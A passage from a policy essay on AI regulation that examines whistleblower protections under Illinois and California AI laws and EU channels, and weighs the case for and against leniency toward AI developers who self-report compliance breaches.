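Illinois's law is weaker than its wording first suggests. An employee who suffers retaliation has to rely on the older Whistleblower Act, because the new act's list of penalties leaves retaliation out. In California, once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Illinois's public-records exemption for employees' reports also seems to contain a drafting error, since it refers to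 section 30 of the new act but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably correct this, but a nervous employee might not want to depend on that.

Neither state lists auditors or evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely disclose information, so staff who answer an Illinois auditor's questions have no express protection under this part of the act. Such protection matters for people like the two researchers who believed OpenAI had dismissed them over their communications with outside evaluators. Ganz and Koch note that legislators cut protection for third-party evaluators from SB 53 late in the process, so a confidentiality agreement can stop evaluators from warning a regulator. Adding auditors to the list of protected recipients would be a small change that would make audit interviews more useful.

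The European Commission has launched a whistleblower tool that keeps submissions confidential, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that companies building products on a developer's model have their own channel for reporting suspected violations. These companies can't be fired for complaining, as an employee might be, but they may fear losing access to the model.

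Legal protection is of little use if staff think nobody will act on their reports. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier developers' employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. All the respondents were "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people responded, and employees who distrust the authorities may have been more likely to take part, so the true figure for all staff is surely below 100%. Still, officials need to understand what evaluations are before they can act on a report that one is missing. As a first step, California's attorney general had announced plans to hire an AI expert.

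### If leniency is a mistake

Under some of these remedies, the public would have to accept lower penalties, less information or slower enforcement in return for more candour, and there are serious arguments against that trade-off.

Leniency can excuse negligence. In most industries, regulators can forgive small failures because companies learn from them before something worse happens. But an AI developer's first serious failure might be catastrophic, and nobody may know at the time whether a breach was small. A skipped test looks the same in the records whether the model is harmless or could help someone build a weapon. Other industries exclude serious harm from leniency, but this only partly solves the problem, because a developer whose breach caused no harm may have been lucky.

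Confidential reports also let officials and developers decide together what the public should know, and both may prefer to avoid embarrassment. Large developers can benefit most, since they can afford compliance teams to find breaches, draft reports and talk to the regulator regularly. In its guidelines, the European Commission promises "increased trust" to companies that sign the Code. Signing is free, but Google can carry out the commitments more easily than a start-up can. The Commission reduces this advantage slightly by offering particular consideration to developers releasing their first high-risk model.

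If these critics are right, lawmakers should drop discounts, grace periods and safe harbours for developers, and limit confidentiality to details that would help an attacker or identify a whistleblower. They could still raise penalties for concealment, protect more employees and have auditors search the original records. Auditors could still test how well a developer finds its own faults, without promising it a lower fine. An office that studies incidents would still be useful, though it would probably receive few voluntary reports.

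Without leniency, though, penalties would have to be much higher. In the worked example, the fine needed to make public reporting worthwhile was about 75 times California's maximum, even with a good auditor.
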